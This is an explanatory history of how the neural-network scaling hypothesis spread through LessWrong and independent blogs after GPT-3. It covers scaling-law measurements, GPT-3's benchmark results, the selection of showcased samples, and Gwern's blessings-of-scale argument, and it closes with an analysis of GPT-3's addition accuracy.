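# How the scaling hypothesis spread on LessWrong and independent blogs after GPT-3

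## Scaling laws, GPT-3 and the claim built on them

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that neural networks will become generally intelligent, without further basic inventions, if people make them large enough and train them on enough varied data. The idea is decades old, but it found a wide audience only in 2020. In January, researchers at the AI company OpenAI published measurements of how language models improve with size. In May, they published GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times larger than its predecessor. Gwern Branwen (2020) gave the claim its best-known statement that month in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Bloggers and forum users spent the summer arguing over what the two results implied for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks a human can.

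Much of that argument mixed measurements with guesses about what they meant. The measurements are the easier part.

### What loss measures

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word, and OpenAI's models of this period had a vocabulary of about 50,000 of them. The program uses a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are random too. Training runs real text through the network, compares the prediction at each position with the token that actually comes next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have given that token a higher probability. People don't have to label the text, because the correct answer at each position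 is the next token.

Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its loss. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token, and researchers report the average over text kept out of training. The loss is in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base two; one nat is about 1.44 bits. A blind guess among 50,257 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats, and a model that typically gives the true token one chance in ten has a loss of 2.3 nats. No predictor can reach a loss of zero, which would require certainty about every next token, because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable.

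Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It grows with both the size of the network and the amount of training text, at roughly six operations per parameter for every token. The usual unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second sustained for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations.

### The power laws of January 2020

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained many transformers, the network design that the GPT models share. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the tables that turn tokens into numbers. The training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

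They found that loss falls as a power law in each of three quantities: parameters, data and compute. For compute the law reads L = (C₀ / C)^0.050, where L is the loss in nats, C is the training compute, spent in the best way, and C₀ is a fitted constant. The exponent is the number to look at. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, which is 0.89, so a tenfold bill buys a cut of about 11%. The exponents for parameters (0.076) and data (0.095) are a little kinder. Working all three through gives the fraction of the original loss that remains after an increase, provided that the other two quantities are not holding the model back:

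| Increase | In parameters | In data | In compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2× | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 10× | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 100× | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 1,000× | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.71 |

To halve the loss by way of compute takes a factor of 2^20, or about a million.

The regularity of the result impressed people. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of a bend at the upper end. Details that engineers had spent years on turned out to matter little. For example, the ratio of a network's width to its depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on loss, as long as the parameter count stayed the same. A lab could therefore train some small models, fit a line to their losses, and extend it to estimate the loss of a larger model before training it.

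The fits also came with advice on how to use more compute. Most of it should go into a larger network, with the amount of text growing much more slowly, and training should stop well before the loss levels off. This advice held up less well than the rest of the work. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, revised the split in favour of more data, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces the disagreement largely to how the two teams counted parameters.

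A power law of this sort is a fit to data, and nobody had derived it from first principles. Under the formula, loss would keep falling towards zero, which cannot happen with real language, and Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must eventually flatten. Later treatments add a constant for the loss that no model can remove. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, includes that constant in its definition and treats the law as a local empirical model, because different experimental set-ups give different slopes. In early 2020, the open question was how far the trend would continue past 1.5 billion parameters.

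### GPT-3

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with nearly the same design as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. They ranged from 125 million parameters to 175 billion, and the largest is the one called GPT-3. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest previous comparable model from any lab had 17 billion. Each of the eight was trained on 300 billion tokens of filtered web pages, books and Wikipedia. For GPT-3 that is fewer than two tokens per parameter, a low ratio that followed directly from the advice in the January scaling-laws paper.

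By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the training run took about 3.15 × 10^23 operations. *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives a matching total of 3,640 petaflop/s-days and adds that this was only about twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program from three years earlier.

Brown and colleagues report that loss kept following the power law for two more orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations. Gwern uses the fitted curve to estimate GPT-3's loss at about 1.73 nats per token. That corresponds to a probability of slightly more than one in six for the correct next token, compared with about one in ten for GPT-2. The formula from January gives a loss of 1.76 for GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute. The two fits use different test text and count compute slightly differently, so the close match is probably partly luck.

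The essay describes this as a halving of GPT-2's loss. This appears to be a unit error, because the essay compares 3.3 for GPT-2, which is in bits, with 1.73 for GPT-3, which is in nats. In the same unit, the loss fell by about a quarter. That is still a large drop by the standards of the table above, but anyone who assumes that GPT-3's gains came from halving the loss, and predicts from that what the next halving would bring, is starting from the wrong number.

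Few-shot learning caught most readers' attention more than loss did. The term, which appears in the title of the GPT-3 paper, means doing a task from a handful of examples placed in the prompt, with no change to the model's parameters. nostalgebraist (2020), a blogger who worked in language processing, illustrated it with a prompt that gives the capitals of France, Spain and Lithuania in question-and-answer form, followed by the same question about Brazil with the answer left blank. A model that continues the pattern correctly has done the task. Until then, engineers had usually fine-tuned models, which means taking a trained model and training it again on thousands of labelled examples of a single task. For few-shot learning, GPT-3 was limited to the examples that fit in its window of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100.

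GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many, ahead of fine-tuned systems that also had no documents to consult. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 86.4%, some 18 points above the previous record. It did worse on Natural Questions, which requires finer factual detail, scoring 29.9% against 36.6% for a fine-tuned model with a sixteenth of the parameters. Brown and colleagues also list tests of inference and reading comprehension on which it struggled. They disclose that a bug had left some test questions in the training text and that retraining would have cost too much. According to their analysis, the effect on most scores was minimal.

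Average accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose with model size, and it rose faster when the prompt contained examples. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from scaling up the model and its data.

The scaling law had predicted the model's loss but not those abilities. Before training GPT-3, OpenAI thought it plausible that learning from examples in the prompt would also improve with scale, but had no curve to predict by how much. Gwern, whose essay is as enthusiastic about GPT-3 as anything from that year, concedes in it that nobody he knew of had forecast in numbers which abilities would appear at which model size.

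### The law and the two hypotheses

Three claims were in circulation, then, and people often slid from one to another mid-argument.

- **The scaling law.** A model's prediction error falls as a power of its size, its data or its training compute. This is a measurement, good over the range that somebody has measured.
- **The weak scaling hypothesis.** Scale is necessary for AGI, but researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece.
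- **The strong scaling hypothesis.** Given a suitable design that already exists, larger networks and more varied training are enough.

Gwern named the two hypotheses. In the copy of *The Scaling Hypothesis* online in August 2026, the strong version is that once there is an architecture that scales and applies fairly uniformly, as the brain's does, people can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge "as the easiest way to optimize for all the tasks & data". That copy contains passages dated October 2020 and October 2025, so its wording may differ from what readers saw in May 2020.

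Gwern attributes the weak version to DeepMind, which by this account expected to rebuild something like a mammalian brain module by module, with each module huge, expensive and in need of its own invention. This is an outsider's description, and a rather unflattering one, but the position is real and GPT-3 did little to weaken it. A researcher who held it could accept every number in both OpenAI papers, agree that language prediction scales very well, and still regard the transformer as one finished module, with several more to come.

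The strong hypothesis follows from the scaling law only if three further things are true. Loss has to keep falling on the same trend well beyond GPT-3, lower loss has to bring general reasoning and not just smoother prose, and more of the same sort of training has to supply whatever AGI needs besides predicting text. GPT-3 provided direct evidence on the first by extending the trend a hundredfold in compute. Its few-shot learning was suggestive evidence for the second, and it provided almost no evidence on the third.

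### Earlier believers

The strong hypothesis had a small following before there were scaling curves to support it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had argued since the 1970s that AI was held back mostly by hardware. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that this view went against the orthodoxy of the time. Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

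Moravec compared nerve tissue with programs that do the same job. Computer vision code that matches the edge and motion detection of the human retina needs about 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated that the brain's equivalent was 100 million MIPS. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, then extrapolated the trend in hardware prices and predicted that cheap machines would reach that level in the 2020s. Gwern treats this as a successful forecast, and it did hold up well on hardware. But anyone who credits Moravec for it should also count the earlier forecast in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), which suggested that a millionfold gap in computing power could close within ten years and bring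 human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error, made a more general version of the claim. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of research that general methods which exploit computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin", because computation keeps getting cheaper. People constantly quoted this in the scaling debates to support the strong hypothesis. It is also compatible with the weak one, since someone can agree with Sutton about general methods and still think that no one has found the decisive method yet.

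The believers in scaling who mattered most in practice were those with a budget. Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei both worked at OpenAI. Amodei guided the scaling-law project, and he and Sutskever are listed last on the GPT-3 paper, where senior researchers usually appear. Gwern's essay quotes Sutskever as saying in the summer of 2019, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." The essay also counts Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, among the early believers, which suggests that the two labs were less sharply divided than it describes elsewhere.

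### LessWrong, Gwern and nostalgebraist

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, founded the forum and group blog LessWrong in 2009. Its members post long essays on reasoning, forecasting and AI risk, and vote on one another's posts and comments. By 2020 a good share of the people working on AI safety read it or wrote for it. Few of its regulars had trained a large model, so they relied on a handful of writers who followed the technical papers closely.

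Gwern, an independent researcher who writes under that name, was one of them. Gwern's website carried long, heavily annotated essays on statistics, genetics and machine learning, along with poetry written by GPT-2, and its newsletter had just outgrown a mailing service with a limit of 5,000 subscribers, according to *May 2020 News* (2020). In the essay on scaling, Gwern admits "I was wrong and they were right", having been highly sceptical of the idea in the years after 2004, when it seemed like numerology.

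nostalgebraist wrote on Tumblr, reposted to LessWrong, and ran a Tumblr bot built on GPT-2. Slate Star Codex's *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post* (2020), by the widely read blogger Scott Alexander, leaned on both writers and described them as people whom Alexander broadly trusted on AI. They had read the same paper in the same week of May. Gwern came away thinking that the strong hypothesis might well be true, and nostalgebraist that GPT-3 was "just a bigger GPT-2".

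## How the claim reached its readers, May to August 2020

OpenAI put the GPT-3 paper online on 28 May 2020 without a blog post or a press campaign. One passage of *The Scaling Hypothesis* must have been written at about that time, because it describes OpenAI's music generator Jukebox, released on 30 April, as having come out "just weeks ago". In that passage Gwern complains that researchers had shown remarkably little interest, that the few public comments were mostly snide, and that the announcement seemed to have gone almost unnoticed. By the end of July people were arguing about GPT-3 on general news forums. Most of them had probably seen samples of the model's writing, or a summary of somebody's post, without opening the paper.

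### The first two weeks

nostalgebraist's reaction came as two Tumblr posts in the last days of May. The first answered another user who wanted to know how GPT-3 compared with GPT-2, and it opened with a warning that nostalgebraist hadn't read the paper very carefully yet. The second went back to a graph near the front of the paper that the first had overlooked. nostalgebraist then combined the two for LessWrong, where they drew 43 comments.

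The comment with the most votes came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a regular on the forum. Kokotajlo thought the GPT-2 paper had predicted that the same architecture would show increasingly impressive and general abilities when scaled up, and that GPT-3 had confirmed this. nostalgebraist agreed that the result confirmed a familiar and previously untested prediction, but found this less exciting than Kokotajlo did. The thread was sharp in places, but one commenter who was "still hyped" upvoted the post for being a detailed criticism of an important paper. Anyone who came to GPT-3 through this page therefore read the case against the excitement before reaching the enthusiastic replies.

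Gwern's commentary first appeared as a section of the May newsletter, which Gwern also posted to LessWrong. It later moved to its own page, and *May 2020 News* now holds only the section's heading and a line of links. *July 2020 News* (2020) mentions that Gwern had "considerably expanded" the essay by then. The essay kept growing after that. Its remark that a "quarter year" had passed since GPT-3 can't have been written before late August 2020. The abstract mentions the public trying GPT-3 live, which wasn't possible until June. Readers in the first week of June therefore saw a shorter version, without some of the lines people now quote.

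### Scott Alexander's post of 10 June

Alexander's *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post* brought Gwern and nostalgebraist together to a larger audience. Alexander introduced it as a summary of interesting questions that other people, especially those two, had raised, and vouched for both by listing what they had built with GPT-2, which in Gwern's case included music and a sort of chess. Alexander then told readers that the two disagreed "pretty strongly" about what GPT-3 implied, admitted to not knowing enough to settle the disagreement, and warned that the post would be somewhat incoherent as a result.

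Like nostalgebraist, Alexander described GPT-3 on Slate Star Codex as just a much bigger GPT-2, with no revolutionary advance. But he added that OpenAI had aimed to test how networks of this kind scale, and on that reading "just bigger" describes the experiment rather than criticizing it. The two bloggers differed over whether the result was important, which Alexander left open. The post then turned to samples, starting with GPT-2's attempt at a news article, so that readers could judge the overall difference for themselves.

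Alexander left the matter open, which was reasonable for a non-expert writing two weeks after the paper. His readers learned that one of the two writers thought GPT-3 might point the way to general intelligence. This probably helped the strong hypothesis more than an endorsement would have, because it presented a view that had had few adherents as one of two respectable options. A podcast that reads the blog aloud released a 26-minute version two days later.

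### Public access and the samples

On 11 June OpenAI announced an interface that let approved users send GPT-3 a prompt and receive a continuation. Gwern dates the start of public notice to this announcement, which fits, because until then people outside OpenAI could judge the model only by its benchmark scores and the samples OpenAI had released. Gwern thought the scores were nearly useless for this purpose, since results on LAMBADA and similar tests would not lead anyone to expect that the model could write jokes or parodies, and urged readers to look at samples instead.

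Gwern spent much of the early summer producing GPT-3 samples. When Gwern posted one of them, a poem called "The Universe Is a Glitch", to Reddit, one reader took its speaker to be a superintelligent AI that has overcome every technical limit and then meets an idea that persuades it to shut down. The reader was amazed that the model had found this subtext from a title and a vague introduction, and supposed that the training text must include some Greg Egan, a writer of hard science fiction. On 15 July the samples reached MetaFilter, a general-interest link forum, where the thread *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020) presented them as a showcase of dialogue, jokes, poetry and fiction. Within an hour one commenter had quoted Sutton's lesson about general methods and computation, so people who had come for the poems also read a one-sentence version of the argument about scale, without any of its conditions.

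Three days later Kaj Sotala (2020) posted *Collection of GPT-3 results* to LessWrong, having kept seeing "all kinds of crazy reports" and decided to write them down. It began as a Twitter thread. The entries include:

- a web page with a table of countries' GDP and a red button, which GPT-3 coded from a one-sentence description;
- translation from plain English into computer commands and back, and from plain English into legal language;
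- a short medical case in which the model recognised asthma, named a drug for it and identified the receptor that the drug acts on;
- a screening interview for a software job, which it came close to passing.

The list was useful because the reports were scattered over Twitter, Reddit and personal sites, and most would have vanished from view within days. Later LessWrong posts linked to it, including one that tried to extrapolate the performance of future GPT models. Sotala was fairly careful, linking to people who had tricked GPT-3 into talking nonsense and flagging one story from an anonymous image board as possibly fake. But Sotala collected results because they were surprising, and nobody knew how many dull or broken outputs GPT-3 had produced for each one.

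### Hand-picked outputs

Samples could be filtered at several points before they reached readers. The interface had a "best of" setting, which generated several continuations and returned only the one the model rated most probable. According to a comment under Sotala's post, Gwern's preferred settings generated more than ten continuations for each one returned. The user could then discard the result and try again, and decide whether to share it. Other people then chose which of the published samples to pass on.

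Gwern was open about selecting the best outputs and used the amount of selection needed to compare the models. Gwern had to read 50 to 100 GPT-2 poems to find one worth showing, but only three to five GPT-3 poems once the prompt was right. Picking one of n roughly equal candidates supplies log₂ n bits of information, so by this measure Gwern contributed about six bits to each published GPT-2 poem and about two to each GPT-3 poem. The improvement is large, but a reader who saw only the chosen poems from each model would miss it. These figures leave out the work of finding the right prompt, which could take many attempts.

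Selection is worse in conversations, where it compounds. Suppose a model gives a sensible reply 80% of the time. It would give ten sensible replies in a row only about one time in nine, but a user who can redo each bad reply will get such a conversation nearly every time. Kokotajlo had this in mind when he asked another LessWrong user, Sammy Martin, how often he had pressed the undo button. Martin had posted a long, coherent exchange with GPT-3 about how sudden the arrival of powerful AI might be. He had asked for a new answer whenever one was evasive or nonsensical. Usually this wasn't necessary, but some questions had taken several tries.

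Martin also posted a second conversation, produced in the same way, which is more informative because some errors remained. GPT-3 solved x + 2 = 5 correctly, then gave x = 4 for 2x + 6 = 10 and x = 10 for 101 + 10x = 121. The correct answer to both is 2. Asked why it was worse at this than a calculator, it first said that its network had been designed to recognise images, then that it had been trained on romance novels. Someone who read only the first conversation would have formed a very different idea of the model.

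People weren't always sure which model they were using. Many used AI Dungeon, a text adventure game whose paid version ran on GPT-3. Commenters on Sotala's post disagreed over whether the free version used GPT-2 or a small GPT-3, and Gwern added that the smaller GPT-3 models were mostly a waste of time. Some disappointed testers had probably never tried the 175-billion-parameter model.

Sceptics could pick samples too. Janelle Shane, who writes humorously about AI, published a set of absurd GPT-3 answers to simple questions. Gwern tried similar questions with a plainer prompt, got much more sensible replies, and thought part of the problem was that Shane's answers kept veering into comedy. A commenter under Sotala's post suspected that the model had continued Shane's prompts as if they were set-ups for jokes. Gwern concluded from cases like this that a good output proves the model has an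 ability, but a bad one may only reflect a bad prompt.

The rule is sound for showing that an ability exists. A model that can't do something will rarely do it by accident, provided that the task is long or specific enough to rule out luck and the prompt doesn't give the answer away. But much of the excitement that summer was about what GPT-3 could be relied on to do. Judging that requires a success rate, and hardly any of the celebrated samples came with one. A few people did report how they had sampled. The LessWrong user TurnTrout posted an imitation of Yudkowsky's essays and noted that it was the first output, with two real essays as the prompt. That single sample is better evidence than a page of samples with no record of how they were produced. Another user admitted to having skimmed the imitation's last few paragraphs without noticing that a machine had written them.

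### orthonormal and Andy Jones

In the last week of July, two LessWrong posts moved the discussion from GPT-3's samples back to the argument about scaling. The first was *Developmental Stages of GPTs*, posted on 26 July by orthonormal, a user who builds machine-learning models.

orthonormal had believed for years that one or two conceptual breakthroughs separated existing methods from transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. GPT-3 suggested that the number might be zero. The reasoning starts from the fact that GPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 have nearly the same design and differ mainly in size and training compute. Yet their outputs differ in kind, and in a recognisable order. Grammar comes first, then sensible content, then tone and the voice of a particular author. Coherence extends from the phrase to the sentence and then to the paragraph. orthonormal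 compares this with the stages of a child's development, such as learning that hidden objects still exist or that other people have beliefs of their own.

The thesis has two parts. The scale of a network like GPT may correspond to something like a developmental stage, and a moderate number of further stages may be enough for transformative AI, with no added structure. If both are true, some GPT-N will be transformative for an N that isn't very large, and people should put more effort into making such systems safe. orthonormal thought this plausible but made no firm claim about N or the date.

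The analogy to children's developmental stages went beyond Gwern's essay by offering at least an ordering of abilities, which is easier to picture than a loss curve. Gwern had admitted to having no idea which abilities the next drop in loss would bring. But stages are easier to see in hindsight than to measure. orthonormal had three models to go on, and much of the evidence about the third consisted of selected samples, including Gwern's poems. The analogy also doesn't fix the distance between stages, so the next one might require ten times as much compute or a million times as much. And children move through their stages by acting on things and seeing what happens, not by having ever larger brains read more text.

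Commenters on Slashdot, a technology news site, raised that last difficulty in the same week, though in reply to Jones. One granted that GPT-3 could write a nice-looking function in the programming language C but doubted that it could write the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, because it had no mental map of the architecture. Another thought that text alone would never be enough, because a mind has to connect what it reads about dogs with experience of a dog, and that goals were a harder problem still. This commenter expected something like GPT-3 to become one component of a real intelligence, which is roughly the weak scaling hypothesis. orthonormal doesn't really answer this objection, but bets that the missing parts will appear as models grow, as the earlier ones seemed to.

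The other post, *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (Jones, 2020), was about money. An overhang is a state in which people could already build much more powerful AI with existing hardware and budgets, but nobody has tried. Jones worried that GPT-3 had revealed one and would prompt companies like Google to start projects a hundred times larger. A LessWrong editor promoted the post to the site's "curated" selection, which gives a post more prominence than votes alone. The editor liked the post's many rough estimates and singled out a comment by Gwern on the AI labs' strategies. The current version of Gwern's essay has a long passage on the same subject. Ideas moved in both directions between the essay and the forum, so the essay was not a fixed original that other people then spread.

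Slashdot ran two paragraphs of Jones's post on 28 July, and the post also appeared on the programmers' forum Hacker News. On Slashdot it drew 85 comments, many of them scornful. One commenter called GPT-3 a glorified auto-correct, another said it was like every other AI breakthrough of the past 60 years, and a third advised ignoring anything from LessWrong on the grounds that a cult leader ran it. Gwern replied that all the informed commenters must have left Slashdot long ago. Some comments were more thoughtful, including one that drew a comparison with the first popular web browsers because ordinary people were now using language models that only researchers had handled before. LessWrong's editors had recommended the post, but many Slashdot readers had never taken the idea seriously, and little in the thread suggests that the post changed their minds.

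Gwern later set up a separate Reddit forum on scaling, r/MLScaling, and announced it on LessWrong on 30 October 2020. The page *ML Scaling Subreddit* compares research on very large models to high-energy physics, with its special methods, heavy investment and consortia, and includes the question of who will pay among its topics for discussion. In LessWrong's *Scaling Laws* index, the announcement has 21 points and no comments, while the top entry, a July 2022 post by nostalgebraist, has 425 points and 129 comments. Vote counts from different years aren't strictly comparable, but evidently few people wanted a steady supply of scaling papers in 2020, even among those who had spent the summer arguing about GPT-3.

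### Whether the claim hardened in retelling

Gwern's essay is more hesitant than its reputation suggests. Gwern had expected OpenAI's next model to have closer to 100 billion parameters, and was surprised by GPT-3. Several other large models had led Gwern to suspect that the curves were already starting to bend, and that scaling further might become hard to justify at about that size. Gwern ends the abstract by asking whether the 2020s will bring "sigmoid or singularity", a sigmoid being an S-shaped curve that levels off. Gwern thinks the answer depends on investment and the growth of computing power, and calls it unlikely that many organisations will change course, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". Later in the essay, Gwern asks whether GPT-3 will start such a race. An editor's note from October 2025 says that it roughly did, though the abstract on the same page still calls one unlikely.

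The long posts of that summer mostly kept this hesitation. Alexander declined to pick a side, Sotala marked the doubtful entries and orthonormal called the thesis plausible. Jones expected the race that Gwern thought unlikely, but the more extreme scenarios in *Are we in an AI overhang?* all assume that performance keeps improving. If a model a thousand times larger wasn't obviously a challenger to humans, Jones expected progress to slow to the pace of ordinary hardware gains.

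Slashdot's two paragraphs include the projects and the budgets but leave out that condition, on which the rest depends. Each sentence is fair on its own, since the excerpt keeps Jones's "I am worried" and "I think". Some readers read an even stronger claim into it. One of the first replies objected that nobody had shown "hard AI" to be possible, and others pointed out that the summary was about economic effects and had not mentioned hard AI.

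Kokotajlo's popular comment was a milder simplification. OpenAI had expected larger models to be more capable, but readers could easily take "They predicted it and confirmed it" to mean that somebody had forecast few-shot learning at 175 billion parameters, when nobody had.

The most confident version of the claim is Gwern's own one-paragraph description of the essay, which ends with the statement that the deep learning revolution "has begun as foretold". But Gwern admits in the essay that nobody Gwern knew of had predicted it in numbers. An online bibliography entry for *The Scaling Hypothesis* reproduces the description, dates the whole essay to 28 May 2020 and mentions neither the surprise nor the sigmoid. A reader who relies on the entry will credit Gwern with a confident prediction on the day the GPT-3 paper came out.

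Elsewhere the response was more a split than a general hardening of opinion. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist (2021) complained that everyone else seemed either too impressed and scared by the idea of scaling or not impressed and scared enough.

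## The blessings-of-scale argument

Many faults of small neural networks shrink or vanish when people enlarge the network, its training data and the compute, even though nobody has designed a fix for them. Gwern calls this the blessings of scale. Researchers had already seen it with images, games and robots, and Gwern took GPT-3 to be the latest case. *The Scaling Hypothesis* uses this pattern to connect a falling loss curve to a claim about intelligence. It argues that if scale has repeatedly produced properties that experts expected to need clever design, it may produce the missing ones too.

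The blessings-of-scale argument is based on past cases, so its strength depends on how good those cases are and whether there is a reason for the pattern to continue. Gwern offers a long list of cases and a tentative reason.

### What improves with size

Gwern expects improvements to come in a rough order as networks grow. First, training becomes stable, so runs no longer collapse halfway. Then the network generalises to cases it was not trained on. Finally, it picks up new tasks from a few examples, which Gwern calls meta-learning and which includes GPT-3's few-shot learning. In practice, large networks usually generalise better than small ones, even though they can fit the noise in their data and classical statistics suggests that a model with more parameters than it needs will do so.

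The best-established blessing is that larger language models learn more from each token of text. Kaplan and colleagues measured this in 2020, and Gwern still regards it as one of the most universal findings about scaling. Labs don't simply train the largest network that fits on their hardware, because each training step takes more compute in a larger network. The other blessings rest on separate experiments. The essay mentions more than twenty of these, mostly in half a sentence each.

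BigGAN, an image generator, is the essay's example of stability. Training pits a network that produces images against one that classifies them as real or fake, and such runs often collapse. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) reports that processing eight times as many images per training step raised the best previous quality score by 46%. But the larger batches also made training less stable on ImageNet, a standard set of over a million labelled photographs. Runs reached good quality sooner and then collapsed. Training stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of steps only on a much larger Google dataset of 300 million images.

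*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 video games whose levels are generated by a program, so researchers can choose how many levels an agent practises on. Agents that practised on a few hundred levels mastered those but played new ones badly. In some games, agents had to practise on as many as 10,000 levels before they played new levels as well as familiar ones.

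In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019), Xie, Luong and colleagues used one image classifier to label 300 million photographs, then trained a larger classifier on the result. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by only two points over the previous best, but on a set of ordinary photographs selected because they fool classifiers, it rose from 61.0% to 83.7%. Gwern finds the same pattern in other image experiments, where networks keep improving at new tasks after their scores on the original task level off.

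For *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained the network behind its Dactyl robot hand in simulation, constantly varying the friction, the size of the cube and many other conditions. The network's parameters were fixed after training, but it had a memory. When the researchers wiped that memory mid-run, performance dropped and then recovered, which suggests that the network was using it to work out how the current hand and cube behaved. It solved a fully scrambled cube in only about one attempt in five. The essay quotes Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind, who saw similar learning appear with several architectures, as saying "You can't stop it." Botvinick adds that the system must have a memory shaped by reinforcement learning and must train on a series of related tasks.

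These experiments scale different things. In Procgen and Dactyl the important change was the variety of the training tasks, and in BigGAN it was the number of images. Gwern groups network size, compute, data and difficulty together, which fairly describes what labs do, since they usually increase several at once. But these cases give little support to the idea that a larger network would gain new abilities from the same data.

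Gwern's list also has a selection problem like the one with GPT-3's poems. He lists projects in which scaling worked and doesn't say how many were tried. A lab that spends a large budget and gets nothing rarely writes a paper about it. The list shows that the pattern is common and occurs in several fields, which was worth knowing in 2020, but readers can't calculate a success rate from it.

### Many small models in one

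Gwern's explanation starts from the idea that a large network contains a vast number of possible sub-models, each of which uses some of the parameters to predict the data. Many of them overfit, but in different ways. When the network in effect averages over them, their quirks cancel and the simple patterns they share remain. This would explain why large networks don't overfit as badly as classical statistics suggests.

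Gwern uses the phrase "neural nets are lazy" to sum up how training proceeds. It first finds the sub-models that are easiest to represent, which memorise pieces of the data or rely on superficial cues. If the network is small, the data limited or training short, it finds no others, and the network reaches a fairly low loss without learning the underlying rule.

As the training data becomes more varied, a memorising sub-model has to store more with every new example, while a general rule stays the same size. At some point the rule becomes the more compact way to predict the data, and training moves towards it. Gwern explains few-shot learning the same way. If the training text contains thousands of slightly different tasks, storing each separately takes more room than a general procedure for working out the task from its context.

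The pretraining thesis holds that predicting text as well as humans do requires understanding it, but a network might never predict that well. The sub-model account offers a possible reason why training would push the network past shortcuts.

Gwern acknowledged that the blessings-of-scale argument was a conjecture. The essay suggests that the answer lies in "some mix" of several research literatures, and *May 2021 Gwern.net Newsletter* (Gwern, 2021) restates the idea as part of a wider theory of intelligence, offered "as a speculation". The argument is also loose enough in places to fit any result. For example, the essay says GPT-2 had shown little few-shot learning because it was too small or too shallow, or perhaps because it had not been trained for long enough on enough data.

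### A table of sums against a rule

Gwern uses addition as an example. A network can predict the text after "17 + 25 =" either by recalling the stored sum or by adding. Gwern guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space an addition algorithm would need, so for small numbers, memorizing the sums takes less space.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, based on training models on random strings, which contain no rule to learn. This figure allows a rough calculation of how many parameters a model would need to memorize an addition table. For numbers of up to n digits, the table has 10^(2n) entries, and each entry takes enough bits to pick out one sum from all the possible ones.

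| Numbers of up to | Entries in the table | Parameters needed to store it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 digits | 10,000 | 21,000 |
| 3 digits | 1 million | 3 million |
| 5 digits | 10 billion | 49 billion |
| 10 digits | 10^20 | about 10^21 |

The addition method taught in school needs only 200 entries, one for each pair of digits with and without a carried 1, plus a procedure for going from right to left. It works for numbers of any length. Gwern guesses that the rule starts to take up less space than a full table of answers somewhere between two and three digits, and that a full table for five digits would take up more than a quarter of GPT-3.

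But a network only has to store the sums that occur in its training text, not the full table, and most five-digit sums never occur there. Storage can't have been the obstacle for smaller models either, since the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 had ample room for every three-digit sum and still got fewer than one in ten right. The evidence against memorising is that GPT-3 saw most of its text about once. A rule for addition helps predict every sum, while a stored answer helps only if the same sum comes up again, which it rarely does.

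GPT-3's results fit this only in part. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of their three-digit addition problems and found 17, so the model can't have been copying most of its answers. It got about 80% of such problems right, and its mistakes often looked like a forgotten carry. But accuracy fell to about 25% with four digits and about 9% with five. If the model had been applying one rule with the same small chance of error at each digit, accuracy would have fallen only to about 74% with four digits and 69% with five. Gwern blames much of the shortfall, probably rightly, on the model's vocabulary splitting numbers into irregular tokens, and notes that putting commas into the numbers markedly improved five-digit addition.

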